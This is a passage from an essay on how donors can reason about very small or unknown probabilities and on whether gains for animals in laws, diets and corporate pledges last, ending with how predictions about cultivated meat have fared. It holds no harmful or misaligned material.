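Real proposals to prevent extinction differ from the mugger's offer, though. The mugger has no evidence, whereas many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more. A single donation removes only a tiny part of that risk. But a single vote is also very unlikely to decide a national election, and few people think this makes voting foolish.

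### Ignoring very small probabilities

In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and didn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version of this rule, because people who maximise expected value would needlessly end up poor in cases like Pascal's mugging. The rule stops the mugger because it treats the chance that he will keep his promise as zero, however much he offers.

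However, the rule gives different results depending on how someone divides up a risk. Suppose each car journey carries a 1-in-5-million chance of a fatal crash. Under Buffon's rule, a driver should ignore that chance every time and never wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 journeys, the chance of a fatal crash is about 1%, which is too high to ignore under the same rule.

Donations raise the same difficulty. In the first section's example, $10,000 raised humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten billion. Under the rule, each donor should ignore so small an increase. Together, ten million such donors would raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, partly because donors can consider what they achieve together. A donor who agrees can still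 turn away the mugger, but the rule no longer gives her much reason to reject AI safety.

It doesn't help with Hurford's lottery either, because even 1 in 150 is far above Buffon's threshold.

### Using a range of probabilities

A donor could also refuse to pick a single probability. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers a donor who keeps every probability that her evidence allows. Under the maximality rule, she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on all of those probabilities. In the lottery, she should buy a ticket that costs less than 67 cents and refuse one that costs more than $10. At any price in between, she may do either. If the prize doubled to $200, she could still either buy or refuse a $2 ticket, because she would lose 67 cents on average at the worst odds.

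This rule is attractive because it doesn't produce a preference where the evidence supports none. A case where ignorance is harmless helps show how often that might happen in charity. Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they delay others, until the delay changes which child some couple conceives. The effects of that child's life, and of all the lives that follow from it, are unlikely to cancel out. If a million independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, for example, their total is typically about 800 away from zero. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The unknown effects therefore cancel in expected value, and the helper can decide based on the effects she foresees.

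Malaria nets are a harder case, because there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Saving children may increase the population, although parents may respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children. A larger population may be good or bad. Foreign money for health care may also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own government. The arguments on one side don't mirror those on the other, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

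Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on a special experience for a seriously ill child. Suppose a $9,000 gift for malaria nets saves two lives directly, but its long-run effects have an expected value anywhere from 50 lives lost to 50 saved, depending on which reasonable probabilities one uses. The total expected value is then between 48 lives lost and 52 saved. Even if the wish has no long-run effects, the nets do more good than the wish on some of these probabilities and less on others. A donor who only wants to do the most good then has no reason to prefer either.

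Mogensen presents the result as a challenge that effective altruists haven't met, not as a recommendation to give to Make-A-Wish. It is a serious drawback of the maximality rule. The rule can also permit a series of choices that leaves someone worse off for certain. It allows a person to buy the lottery ticket for $5 and then sell it for $4, losing a dollar, because the ticket's value could be anything from 67 cents to $10.

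Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which forbids any option that does worse than another on even one of the probabilities. This rule forbids both buying the $2 ticket and refusing it. She prefers to call it indeterminate which choice is permissible, because that best fits the discomfort people feel. But she points out that choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine have the same structure, and that people who can't make such decisions seem to have a psychological problem rather than a philosophical insight.

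Complex cluelessness weakens Hurford's case at least as much as the case for speculative causes, because his safe option, bed nets, is Greaves's main example of the problem. In a talk, Greaves tentatively suggested that cluelessness favours longtermism, since work to prevent extinction might have more predictable long-run effects than bed nets. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, calls this circular, because it relies on longtermists being right about the effects of their own projects. His objection has some force, since the donors who backed OpenAI were also trying to improve the long-run future.

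### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Even a range of probabilities requires some idea of what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to our decisions. His wider argument is roughly this:

1. A donor who cares equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live, needs a reason to think that a far better reasoner with the same evidence would expect more good from one action than from another.
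2. If her picture of the consequences is too coarse, she can't tell what that reasoner would conclude.
3. Her picture of the whole future is that coarse.

So she has no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. She may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. He might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because he would not have thought of helping to bring about a scientific revolution. They still see being unaware of a possibility as much like ordinary uncertainty, and suggest treating all unimagined possibilities as one extra possibility with its own probability and value. DiGiovanni replies that any value for it would be arbitrary. Not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance is different from knowing that they cancel out.

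One of his readers, for example, had called funding the electrical stunning of farmed shrimps "robustly beneficial in expectation". About six months later, the reader no longer knew whether it did more good than harm, because shrimp farming affects how much cropland people need, and cropland affects how many mites and nematodes live in the soil. If those animals can suffer, they might matter more than the shrimps because there are so many of them.

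Some readers objected that we are unaware of most details in easy decisions too. For example, a die can land in countless positions, yet we can still give a six a one-in-six chance. DiGiovanni answers that a gambler cares only about the number on top, whereas an impartial donor cares about the welfare of every being that will ever live. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle how coarse our knowledge has to be before a best guess becomes worthless.

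Others said that the argument can't change what anyone should do, because if it is right, no action is better than any other, and nobody loses by acting as if it were wrong. This reply works only for someone with no other values. A woman who also thinks she has a special duty to people near her would neglect that duty by spending everything on the far future just in case the argument failed.

The Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques in 2026. It drew 76 essays, and Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay significantly changed their minds. But two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni, so the panel's verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

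*The Learning Trap*, an entry by dan.pandori (2026), used simulated agents to compare acting on best guesses with treating many options as incomparable. Such tests can show which approach works better when a programmer has specified the possible outcomes, but DiGiovanni's argument is about a world where nobody can list them.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to expect the future to contain things nobody has thought of. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we can't predict by scientific methods what we will discover, because we can't know today what we will learn only tomorrow. Therefore, we can't predict the future course of history.

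Masrani uses this argument against longtermism. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the argument would also imply that planning for climate change is pointless. How much harm warming does in 2100 will depend on batteries, nuclear fusion and international politics, and nobody can predict these in Popper's sense. People still have good reason to plan. Daniel thought predictions about AI were harder than those about the climate but not different in kind.

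Masrani answers that climate predictions rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while predictions about AI extend trends, which can stop. The 1960 population formula shows that he is right to worry about trends. But we can use physical laws to predict only how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. How much people will emit depends on trends in technology and policy, so Daniel's comparison largely holds. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

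His argument is also weaker against probabilities than against definite predictions. In 2022, nobody could have described in detail the AI system that would win gold at the mathematical olympiad, but the specialists in that year's forecasting tournament estimated the chance of a win more accurately than the superforecasters did.

The argument also doesn't support confident predictions that something won't happen. Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction, but if nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, nobody can rule out AGI in that time either.

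### Avoiding gifts that will probably achieve nothing

Saving four lives for certain has the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance of saving four million. Many donors would choose the four lives because they don't want their gift to achieve nothing. In a 2019 talk at the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Lara Buchak discussed both this attitude, called risk aversion, and uncertainty aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds.

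Buchak's theory of risk aversion replaces the probability p of the better outcome with a risk-weighted figure r(p). For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the formula is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

A cautious person might use r(p) = p². In Hurford's lottery, she ends up either $2 poorer or $98 richer. Even at the best possible odds, a 1-in-10 chance of winning, the ticket is worth −2 + 0.01 × 100, or −$1, to her, so she refuses it. She wouldn't play unless the chance was above about 1 in 7. Risk aversion is attractive here mainly because it can settle the decision without anyone having to find out the odds.

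It also reverses the first section's comparison. The research grant had, in effect, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^17 people. Squaring the probability makes the grant worth one ten-millionth of a life, compared with four lives for the malaria nets. Much milder caution would also put the nets ahead, since if r(p) is p raised to a power, any power above about 1.37 is enough.

These results assume the donor is cautious about the difference her own gift makes. If she is instead cautious about how the world turns out, the same formula can favour the research. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and survival is all that matters. With r(p) = p², a small increase in that chance is worth 1.6 times as much as in an ordinary expected-value calculation. A person who most wants to avoid a terrible future may therefore have more reason to fund work to prevent extinction.

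When many donors are each cautious about their own gift, they can also save fewer lives in total. Imagine 1,000 donors who can each either save four lives for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor with r(p) = p² values the gamble at a tenth of a life and chooses to save the four. If all the donors do this, they save 4,000 people, whereas gambling on independent projects would save 10,000 on average, with about a 97% chance of saving more than 4,000. The example is less relevant to AI safety, where many grants might fail together because they rely on the same mistaken view of the danger.

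Rethink Priorities doesn't consider the arguments for any one of these approaches decisive. It still calculates expected values, but it now plans to compare them with the results of risk-averse theories and look for options that do well under several theories. Its staff member Laura Duffy found one such option, corporate campaigns for chickens, in an analysis that counted effects on only the next few generations. According to Rethink Priorities, these campaigns were never the worst choice.

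### Splitting resources and paying for information

Donors who are unsure about their ethical views face a similar problem, because they must combine those views into one decision. *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) tests how much the method of combining them matters. Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, spread his confidence over several ethical theories and combined them in different ways, leaving the theories and the facts unchanged. Depending on the method, the cause that received at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, was global health, animal welfare or preventing global catastrophes.

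The allocation also depended on the list of projects. Davis began with nine, three for each cause, then added one that would reduce the cruellest forms of pest control. This substantially changed the allocation under the Borda method, which gives a project points for every other project that a theory ranks below it.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. A donor is 60% confident in an outlook that ranks nets above hens and 40% confident in one that ranks hens above nets. Nets win by 60 points to 40. She then adds pest control as a third option, which comes last in the first outlook and between hens and nets in the second. Nets now get 120 points and hens 140, so hens win, although her opinion of nets and hens hasn't changed.

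Davis regards such results as evidence for diversifying. They are a good reason not to be very confident that one cause is best, but they don't show how a donor should divide the money. An equal split among three causes is another method of combining opinions, and each cause's share would change if someone grouped the causes differently.

A donor who maximises expected value on a best guess has little reason to split a small gift, because the project that does the most good per dollar should get every dollar until the returns diminish. A donor who dislikes unknown odds has a better reason to split. Suppose she is unsure which of two outlooks is right. One $10,000 gift saves ten lives if the first is right and none if the second is, while another gift does the reverse. If the chance that the first outlook is right could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, each gift can be expected to save somewhere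 between two and eight lives. Splitting the money equally saves five lives whichever outlook is right, but gives up the chance of saving ten.

Paying for information can help whichever approach a donor takes. Suppose the lottery buyer thinks the odds are equally likely to be 1 in 150 or 1 in 10. If she buys a ticket without learning the odds, she gains $3.33 on average. If she learns them first, she buys only if they are 1 in 10 and gains $4 on average, so the information is worth 67 cents. If she thinks the 1-in-10 odds have only a 1-in-7 chance of being right, buying without learning the odds breaks even on average, and the information is worth $1.14. It is worth more here because she is less sure what to do. A foundation that plans to buy thousands of tickets should be willing to pay thousands of times as much.

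By that standard, effective altruists may be spending too little on finding out which causes are best. Rethink Priorities estimates that comparisons between causes received 2% of the movement's resources for setting priorities in 2025. It has an interest in such comparisons, because its advice and its new fund cover several causes, but the figure is low for a movement whose main question is where money does the most good.

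Donors can't buy all the information they want. Someone who plays Hurford's lottery often enough can work out the odds from how often she wins, but a donor who funds work against extinction will never find out whether her donation prevented it. She can pay to learn whether a monitoring method catches AI agents that break their rules, or whether a campaign gets hens out of cages, but no study she can fund will measure how either affects the year 2500.

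## Would changes in values and laws won for animals last?

A campaign that gets hens out of cages helps birds that are alive now, and researchers can count them. Some advocates think that by winning concern for animals today, such campaigns could also change how people treat other creatures, and perhaps digital minds, for centuries. A donor can rely on this lasting effect only if four claims are true.

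1. Campaigns change attitudes, laws or business practices.
2. The changes last for a very long time and would not have happened anyway.
3. They affect far more beings than exist today.
4. They leave those beings better off on balance.

Researchers have tested the first claim fairly well and the second a little. The third and fourth rest on argument.

### The case for a far-future effect

In a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, Brian Tomasik argued that most minds in the far future may run on computers, because machines survive in space more easily than bodies and send signals much faster than nerves. He expects people to give rights to AI systems that resemble humans and can describe their feelings, but he worries more about programs that work unseen inside larger systems and can't complain. If such programs can suffer, they will be in a similar position to fish or insects now. People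 who have learned to care about animals that can't speak for themselves may find it easier to care about these programs.

Tomasik claimed only that advocacy should slightly lower the chance that our descendants tolerate suffering on a vast scale, because values may be "somewhat sticky". He also thought that technology, politics and economics had probably influenced history more than values had, which weakens his argument for trying to change values.

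Moral circle expansion means widening the set of beings whose interests people take into account. In *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit suggest that a change in human values could be an attractor state, a condition the world tends to stay in once it gets there. They favor changing values over narrower projects because attitudes affect farming, wildlife and technology together. They also warn that neglecting animals now could make it harder to include digital minds later.

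O'Brien (2024) gives a reason to abolish animal farming before people settle other planets. Settlers who still farm animals will probably take the animals and the practice with them, and if people on Earth later reject farming, the colonies might not follow. If farming were abolished first, settlers would leave without livestock and without believing they needed any.

A common objection is that better technology or moral progress will solve the problem without help from campaigners. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) reply that technology has so far mostly made it easier to use animals in large numbers, with insect farming as a recent example. They also call it self-defeating to rely on moral progress as a reason not to promote it. They are right that somebody has to promote it, but a donor needs to know what one more campaign adds, and moral progress could depend on advocacy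 in general without depending much on her donation.

Some advocates conclude that expanding the moral circle should come before aligning AI with its designers' aims. They argue that preventing extinction preserves whatever future follows, and that a future full of suffering may not be worth preserving. They admit that technical research is probably easier than changing a whole society's values.

80,000 Hours once guessed that intense efforts could cut factory farming in the United States by 10% to 90%, and that the resulting spread of more humane attitudes would raise the expected value of humanity's future by 0.01% to 0.1%. Evira, who quotes this guess in *Does improving animal rights now improve the far future?*, could not see how the attitudes would have that effect. The reply included several possible routes, among them the chance that technology or a totalitarian government locks in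 our values this century, and a concession that nobody had studied the figure in depth. With the first section's 10^15 expected future people, even 0.01% is equivalent to 100 billion lives, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess, as it did with the made-up figure for AI research.

### How long laws last

The best evidence about persistence comes from American referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, tracked more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly accepted or rejected since 1900, according to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A measure that gets 50.5% is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so any later difference between them is likely due to one having passed and the other having failed.

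In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff reports that a century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the policies that failed were adopted in the first few decades, and after that the gap closed much more slowly. He estimates that half of the difference was gone after about 50 years, and that winning a close vote probably keeps a policy in place for at least 100 extra years on average.

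Analysts in the effective altruism movement had usually assumed that a change in law would last about five years. One reader objected that the analysts had chosen a short period partly to allow for other uncertainties, such as the chance that the benefits fade while the law stays the same. Freitas-Groff accepted the point but still thought five or ten years was about ten times too short.

These figures can replace the invented rate of 5% a year in the earlier example of a law. The table shows how likely a difference made in 2026 is to survive until 2500.

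| How the difference fades | Chance that it lasts until 2500 |
|---|---|
| 5% a year, as in the earlier example | 3 in 100 billion |
| 0.9% a year, which leaves 40% after a century | 1.3% |
| Half in the first 50 years, then 0.45% a year | 7.5% |

The last two rows extrapolate a curve to nearly five times the range of the data. Only votes held before the mid-1920s can show what happens after a hundred years, and few of those can have been about farm animals. Still, the study gives a donor good reason to reject the 5% rate for laws, and changing the rate matters a great deal.

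Votes on animal welfare measures may not typically be close. California's 2018 ban on selling eggs from caged hens won about 63% of the vote, and a measure that popular would have had a good chance of passing later if it had failed. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, which would reduce 40 points to roughly 30. Policies that got heavy news coverage or directly affected many people also persisted somewhat less. But a campaign that puts a neglected idea on the ballot has a larger effect than one that helps an existing proposal pass. He estimates the later effect of a successful campaign at around 60 points, though this requires stronger assumptions.

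His results support the claim that laws last, but his explanation is less helpful to advocates because it does not depend on laws making people kinder. In his account, people mostly stop thinking about an issue after the vote, so nobody takes the trouble to reverse the result. He found no evidence that voters change their minds because a policy passed, or that passing a policy builds support for it. He found only slight signs that a measure leads to stronger versions of itself, and he did not test whether banning one cruel practice leads to bans on others.

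Defeats last as well. In 2014, Missouri voters added a right to farm to the state constitution by about 2,400 votes out of nearly a million, despite opposition from animal welfare groups. If that vote follows the usual pattern, it will still make a difference long after everyone who campaigned on it has died.

A law can also stay in force without having any effect. A ban on cages does nothing once nobody keeps hens, and Freitas-Groff suspects that technology will make many policies irrelevant before politicians repeal them. The 7.5% in the table is therefore at best the chance that a law still differs in 2500, and the chance that the difference affects any animal is lower.

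### Changing what people eat

The evidence that people can be persuaded to eat less meat is much weaker. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined 41 randomised trials with about 87,000 participants in total. Each trial had to measure what people ate at least a day after the treatment began, a modest requirement that many studies don't meet. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If consumption follows a bell curve, the average person in the treated group eats less meat than 53% of the untreated group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

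Appeals to animal welfare had less effect than appeals to health or the environment. Their average effect was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Green and colleagues corrected for successful studies being more likely to get published, the overall average fell to 0.01.

The 2% conversion rate that Hurford wanted controlled studies to confirm would be hard to detect in these trials. If 2% of a group gave up meat and nobody else changed, the group's average meat consumption would fall by 2%. That is 0.04 standard deviations if the standard deviation between people is half the average. A drop of this size is close to the estimate for animal welfare appeals and well within its margin of error, but slightly above 0.033, the upper limit of the estimate corrected for publication bias. So the trials neither confirm nor clearly rule out Hurford's 2%.

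Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, were critical of the paper on the whole (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). One of them objected to the exclusion of small studies, the handling of missing data and a good deal of guesswork in calculating effect sizes (Jan, 2025, *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*). A better review might find a larger effect. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies with weaker methods, the average effect rose to 0.2, though they attribute the rise to those methods.

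For a claim about the far future, the size of an effect matters less than whether it lasts, and the few trials with follow-up have mixed results. In *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, researchers gave people free meat substitutes, recipes and information for four weeks. By the end, the participants were eating 63 grams less meat a day than the control group, about half of what they had eaten before. Four weeks after the free food stopped, the difference was 39 grams. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every four weeks, about a tenth of a gram would be left after a year, although some people may have changed for good.

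*The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* asked French students to pledge to eat less meat. They ate less than the control group during the month, but three months later there was no difference, because the control group had by then cut down just as much. The students who pledged were still eating less meat than at the start, so without a control group the pledge would have seemed to have a lasting effect.

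The most encouraging result comes from an American college where students heard a talk about meat and climate change. Jalil and colleagues' *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023) reports that meat consumption fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years and more than 100,000 meal choices. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* describes what seems to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment, covering 215 students and one academic year. In that analysis, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% after the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its old level. The control group ate more meat from the beginning, at 65% to 67%, so whether the effect appears to last may depend on how the researchers adjusted for the initial gap.

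Even if the three-year result is right, it doesn't show that the change would last a century. Advocates can fairly reply that these trials miss a campaign's effects on people outside the trial. Someone who stops eating meat may influence friends or give a restaurant a reason to change its menu. And if the control group hears the same news, comparing the two groups would hide part of the effect. The true effect could therefore be larger, but nobody has measured how much larger or how long it lasts.

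### Companies' promises

In the past decade, campaigners have put much of their effort into getting companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies have kept many of their promises to do so, but not all. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States within ten years, and finished about two years early. The supermarket chain Kroger promised in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but later lowered its target to about 70% by 2030. Across the country, roughly two in five hens lived outside cages by 2024, up from about one in ten in 2016.

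Company pledges probably last less well than laws. A law stays in force when people stop paying attention, but a company that has pledged to change suppliers by a certain date has to keep spending money, and may stop if nobody is watching. The risk is greatest before the change is complete, because once a farmer has torn out the cages and built new barns, going back costs money too. Freitas-Groff also guesses that company policies are less persistent than laws, but says he is very uncertain.

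### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Advocates who expect moral change to last often point to the abolition of slavery. Most large societies once accepted slavery, but today no country's law permits it. If a fairly small group of campaigners caused that change, a similar group might do the same for animals. But if slavery was going to end anyway, the campaigners brought the date forward, and their effect ended when abolition would otherwise have come.

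O'Brien cites William MacAskill's discussion of abolition to support the view that moral progress isn't inevitable. There is some good evidence for this view. The main British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade only twenty years later, in 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher answered in the 1970s that the colonies were still doing well in 1807 and that Britain acted against its own economic interest. Britain then used its navy and treaties to press other countries to stop trading slaves, so a different vote in Parliament could have affected the slave trade far beyond Britain.

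But people outside Britain were also ending slavery. Vermont had banned adult slavery in 1777, and Pennsylvania had begun to phase it out in 1780. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force in the 1790s. Ideas about natural rights were spreading in many countries, and industrial employers were coming to rely on wage workers. Drescher's evidence shows that economic pressure didn't force Britain to act in 1807, but it might still have done so by 1850 or 1900.

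France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. This history can support either view, since it shows that moral progress can be reversed and suggests that a failed reform can return.

For animals, the dispute affects both when the benefits arrive and how large they are. People kill more than 80 billion land vertebrates a year, according to Horta and Rozas. At that rate, a campaign that ended animal farming ten years sooner would spare about 800 billion animals. If farming is going to end this century anyway, that estimate needs no assumption about the far future. A campaign that ended farming when it would otherwise have lasted another thousand years would spare 80 trillion. If a donor gives the first case a 99% chance and the second a 1% chance, about half of the expected benefit comes from the second.

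Browning and Veit make the related point that ending animal farming sooner is worth a lot even if it is certain to end eventually. O'Brien doubts that its end is certain, because people who can make meat without animals may still want the "natural" kind.

Slavery is also an imperfect guide because enslaved people rebelled, escaped and published accounts of their lives, and once free they could organise to stay free. Hens can't defend their gains, so any progress depends on people continuing to care or failing to notice. One person who answered Evira thought that ending factory farming would itself make people care, since people find slavery easier to condemn now that they no longer depend on it. This sounds plausible, but Freitas-Groff looked for this kind of effect after referendums and didn't find it.

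More discouraging precedents are also easy to find. American campaigners against alcohol worked for decades, with great moral seriousness, and won a constitutional amendment in 1919, but it was repealed fourteen years later.

### If values stop changing

If people programme their values into very powerful AI systems, or a world government suppresses dissent, the values of that time might last indefinitely. A change in attitudes towards animals would then only have to survive until this "lock-in".

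Suppose that lock-in, if it happens, comes in 30 years, and that a change in attitudes has a 1% chance of disappearing each year. The change then has a 74% chance of lasting until lock-in. If lock-in has a 10% chance of happening, the change has about a 7% chance of becoming permanent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who takes lock-in seriously might value a campaign whose effects would ordinarily be gone in a century or two. The argument doesn't apply to a change in diet that fades within a year, because it would be gone long before lock-in.

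Evira doubted that anyone would want to freeze their values, since people generally like to think they can learn and improve. This is a reasonable objection to deliberate lock-in. A respondent answered that the values an AI system starts with could still influence where it ends up, and that a dictator who never hears the arguments for animals is unlikely to discover them alone. In O'Brien's example of farms on other planets, distance and habit would also be enough to lock values in without a deliberate decision.

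Changing public opinion also may not change the values that become fixed. If a few engineers or officials make the decision, a campaign that changes the minds of ten million shoppers may not reach them. Evira suspected that working on AI directly would be more efficient. Browning and Veit say that including even a basic concern for animals in AI systems would help, which also suggests that these systems are a more direct target than the public's diet.

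### Whether the effects would be good

A lasting effect is worth pursuing only if it is good, and even for farmed animals this is less certain than it seems. In the trials that Green and colleagues reviewed, interventions to get people to eat less red and processed meat worked best, with an average effect of 0.25. But those trials didn't measure whether people ate more chicken or fish instead. It takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow, and chickens usually live in worse conditions. The interventions that worked best could therefore increase the number of animals that suffer.

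Reforms might also make people comfortable eating animals they believe were treated well. Animal Charity Evaluators took this possibility seriously but judged that bans on cages were more likely to set a useful precedent, though it was quite unsure. It also noted that asking people to change their diets may lead them to think of eating meat as a personal choice, which would make political change harder. If a campaign has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain.

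Wild animals make the problem much harder. Farmed animals eat a great many crops, so ending animal farming would free land, and wild animals would live on some of it. Eating less meat would also slow global warming. Horta and Rozas expect warming to increase the number of land animals by making cold regions habitable. Eating less meat could therefore increase wild populations by freeing land and reduce them by slowing warming.

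Whether more wild animals would be good depends on what their lives are like. Many species have huge numbers of young, nearly all of which starve or get eaten soon after birth. O'Brien assumes that most wild animals have bad lives. Browning and Veit agree that suffering in nature is widespread but doubt that it outweighs the good. If O'Brien is right and the effect on land is the larger one, ending animal farming could harm wild animals more than it helps farmed ones.

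In his main calculation, O'Brien supposes that 10 trillion wild animals die each year after one minute of net suffering each, which comes to about 19 million years of suffering annually. If people spread wildlife to another planet and it survived there for a billion years, the total would be about 19 quadrillion years. Lowering the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points would then prevent 19 trillion years of suffering in expectation, more than a thousand times what he attributes to a year of animal farming. But if each animal had one minute of net happiness instead, the same action would prevent 19 trillion years of happiness in expectation. The 0.1-point reduction is also an invented figure, and O'Brien acknowledges that the value of any such project depends on costs and details that nobody has worked out.

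Greater concern for animals would not necessarily prevent this outcome. Some people who care about nature want to protect species and wild places, whatever life is like for the individual animals. Toby Ord has suggested that humanity could carry species to other planets to save them from extinction, and O'Brien thinks this could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Tomasik noted that environmentalism was more popular than concern about suffering in the wild, so a campaign that makes people love animals might strengthen environmentalism instead.

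Browning and Veit propose leaving the hardest decisions to later generations, and giving them better knowledge and a habit of taking animals' interests seriously. People with that habit could respond to whatever they learned about wild animals, whereas a change in land use has the same effect even if it turns out to be a mistake. This is a good reason to expect better results from changing values than from changing the number of animals. Unfortunately, there is much better evidence that changes in laws last than that changes in values do.

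### What a charity evaluator did about it

Animal Charity Evaluators faced these problems when it reviewed New Harvest, which promotes animal products made from cells, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for some animals. Both groups aim for change more than five years away. The evaluator made rough estimates of their long-term impact but left the estimates out of its reports and decisions.

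It reasoned that far more animals may live in the future than are alive now, so if charities can affect the long term at all, most of their expected impact is probably in the long term. But it understood long-term effects too poorly to say which of the most promising charities would do more good in the long run.

The evaluator also suspected that long-term estimates would be too high. People hesitate to give probabilities below 0.01%, because such low figures sound overconfident. If the true chance that a charity transforms the food system is one in a million, a reviewer who writes 0.01% has overstated its value a hundredfold. Even comparisons between living animals involved a lot of judgement. The evaluator counted moving a hen from a cage to a cage-free barn as 10% as valuable as sparing an animal from farming altogether, after hearing suggestions from 0% to 50%.

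Leaving out long-term effects makes sense if they are about equally good for every charity being compared, but it can exaggerate how much better one charity is than another. Tomasik compared charities for farmed animals with charities for laboratory animals. The farmed-animal charities may help a hundred times as many animals per dollar, but he saw no reason to expect a hundredfold difference in their effects on the far future. Suppose the short-term benefit is 100 for a farmed-animal charity and 1 for a laboratory-animal charity, and each also has a long-term benefit of 1,000. The farmed-animal charity is still better, but only by about 10%, so a small difference in long-term effects could reverse the order.

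The evaluator hoped that social change over decades might be a guide to change over centuries. Freitas-Groff's results give some support to this for laws, at least for the first hundred years, but they don't support using short-term effects to choose between an animal charity and a malaria charity. A donor making that choice can't ignore the long-term effects on the grounds that they are equal, because nobody has given a reason to think they are.

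## How have predictions about the end of animal farming fared?

The effect of a campaign against animal farming depends partly on when such farming would have ended without it. People who predict an early end mostly expect technology to cause it, mainly cultivated meat (also called cultured or lab-grown meat), which companies grow from animal cells in tanks.

In 1931 Winston Churchill predicted that in fifty years people would no longer raise a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing, but would grow "these parts separately under a suitable medium" (quoted in Flynn 2026, *Sunday Edition*). Chicken grown this way first went on sale in December 2020, at a restaurant in Singapore, 39 years later than he predicted.

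### What companies promised

*Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, Rethink Priorities, 2021) gathered 273 public predictions about cultivated meat. The magazine Mother Jones had compiled 186 of them, mostly from companies that hoped to sell the product and a handful of researchers. Of the 84 predictions that had come due, 75 were wrong.

Sixty-five of the 84 predictions were about when cultivated meat would reach the market. All nine correct ones were in this group, and the other 56 had expected it too soon. The predictions about prices, mass production and particular kinds of meat were all wrong. For example, the company Memphis Meats said in 2018 that it would match grocery prices of $3 to $4 a pound by 2021. By January 2022, 90 of the market predictions had reached their deadlines and 10 were right, so their success rate had fallen from 14% to 11%.

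Mullins found that 35% of forecasts made at least ten years ahead came true, but she scored them more leniently than Dullaghan did. For example, in August 2009 Jason Matheny of New Harvest thought companies could be selling cultivated meat burgers and nuggets within ten years. Dullaghan counted this as wrong because cultivated chicken nuggets first went on sale, in Singapore, 16 months too late. Mullins allowed an error of three years either way, so she would have counted it as correct.

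Some of the nine correct predictions were easy to make, however. Three were that a product was "at least" a certain number of years away, which a delay could not prove wrong. In another, the company Eat Just announced in December 2020 that it would sell its nugget that week. Nobody correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead.

Every wrong prediction was too optimistic, partly because of the wording. Someone who says "within five years" can only be wrong if the event comes later than that. But the speakers chose those deadlines and could have chosen later ones.

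Companies have a reason to name early dates, since few investors would fund a product that might take twenty years, so their predictions may be sales pitches that they never fully believed. Many campaigners regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe, which makes it easy for them to believe that it must be nearly over. People who think the technology is hopeless may not bother to make predictions, which would make the public record look more optimistic than expert opinion. One former cultivated-meat scientist gave the simpler explanation that the technical problems are much harder than most people know or care to admit.

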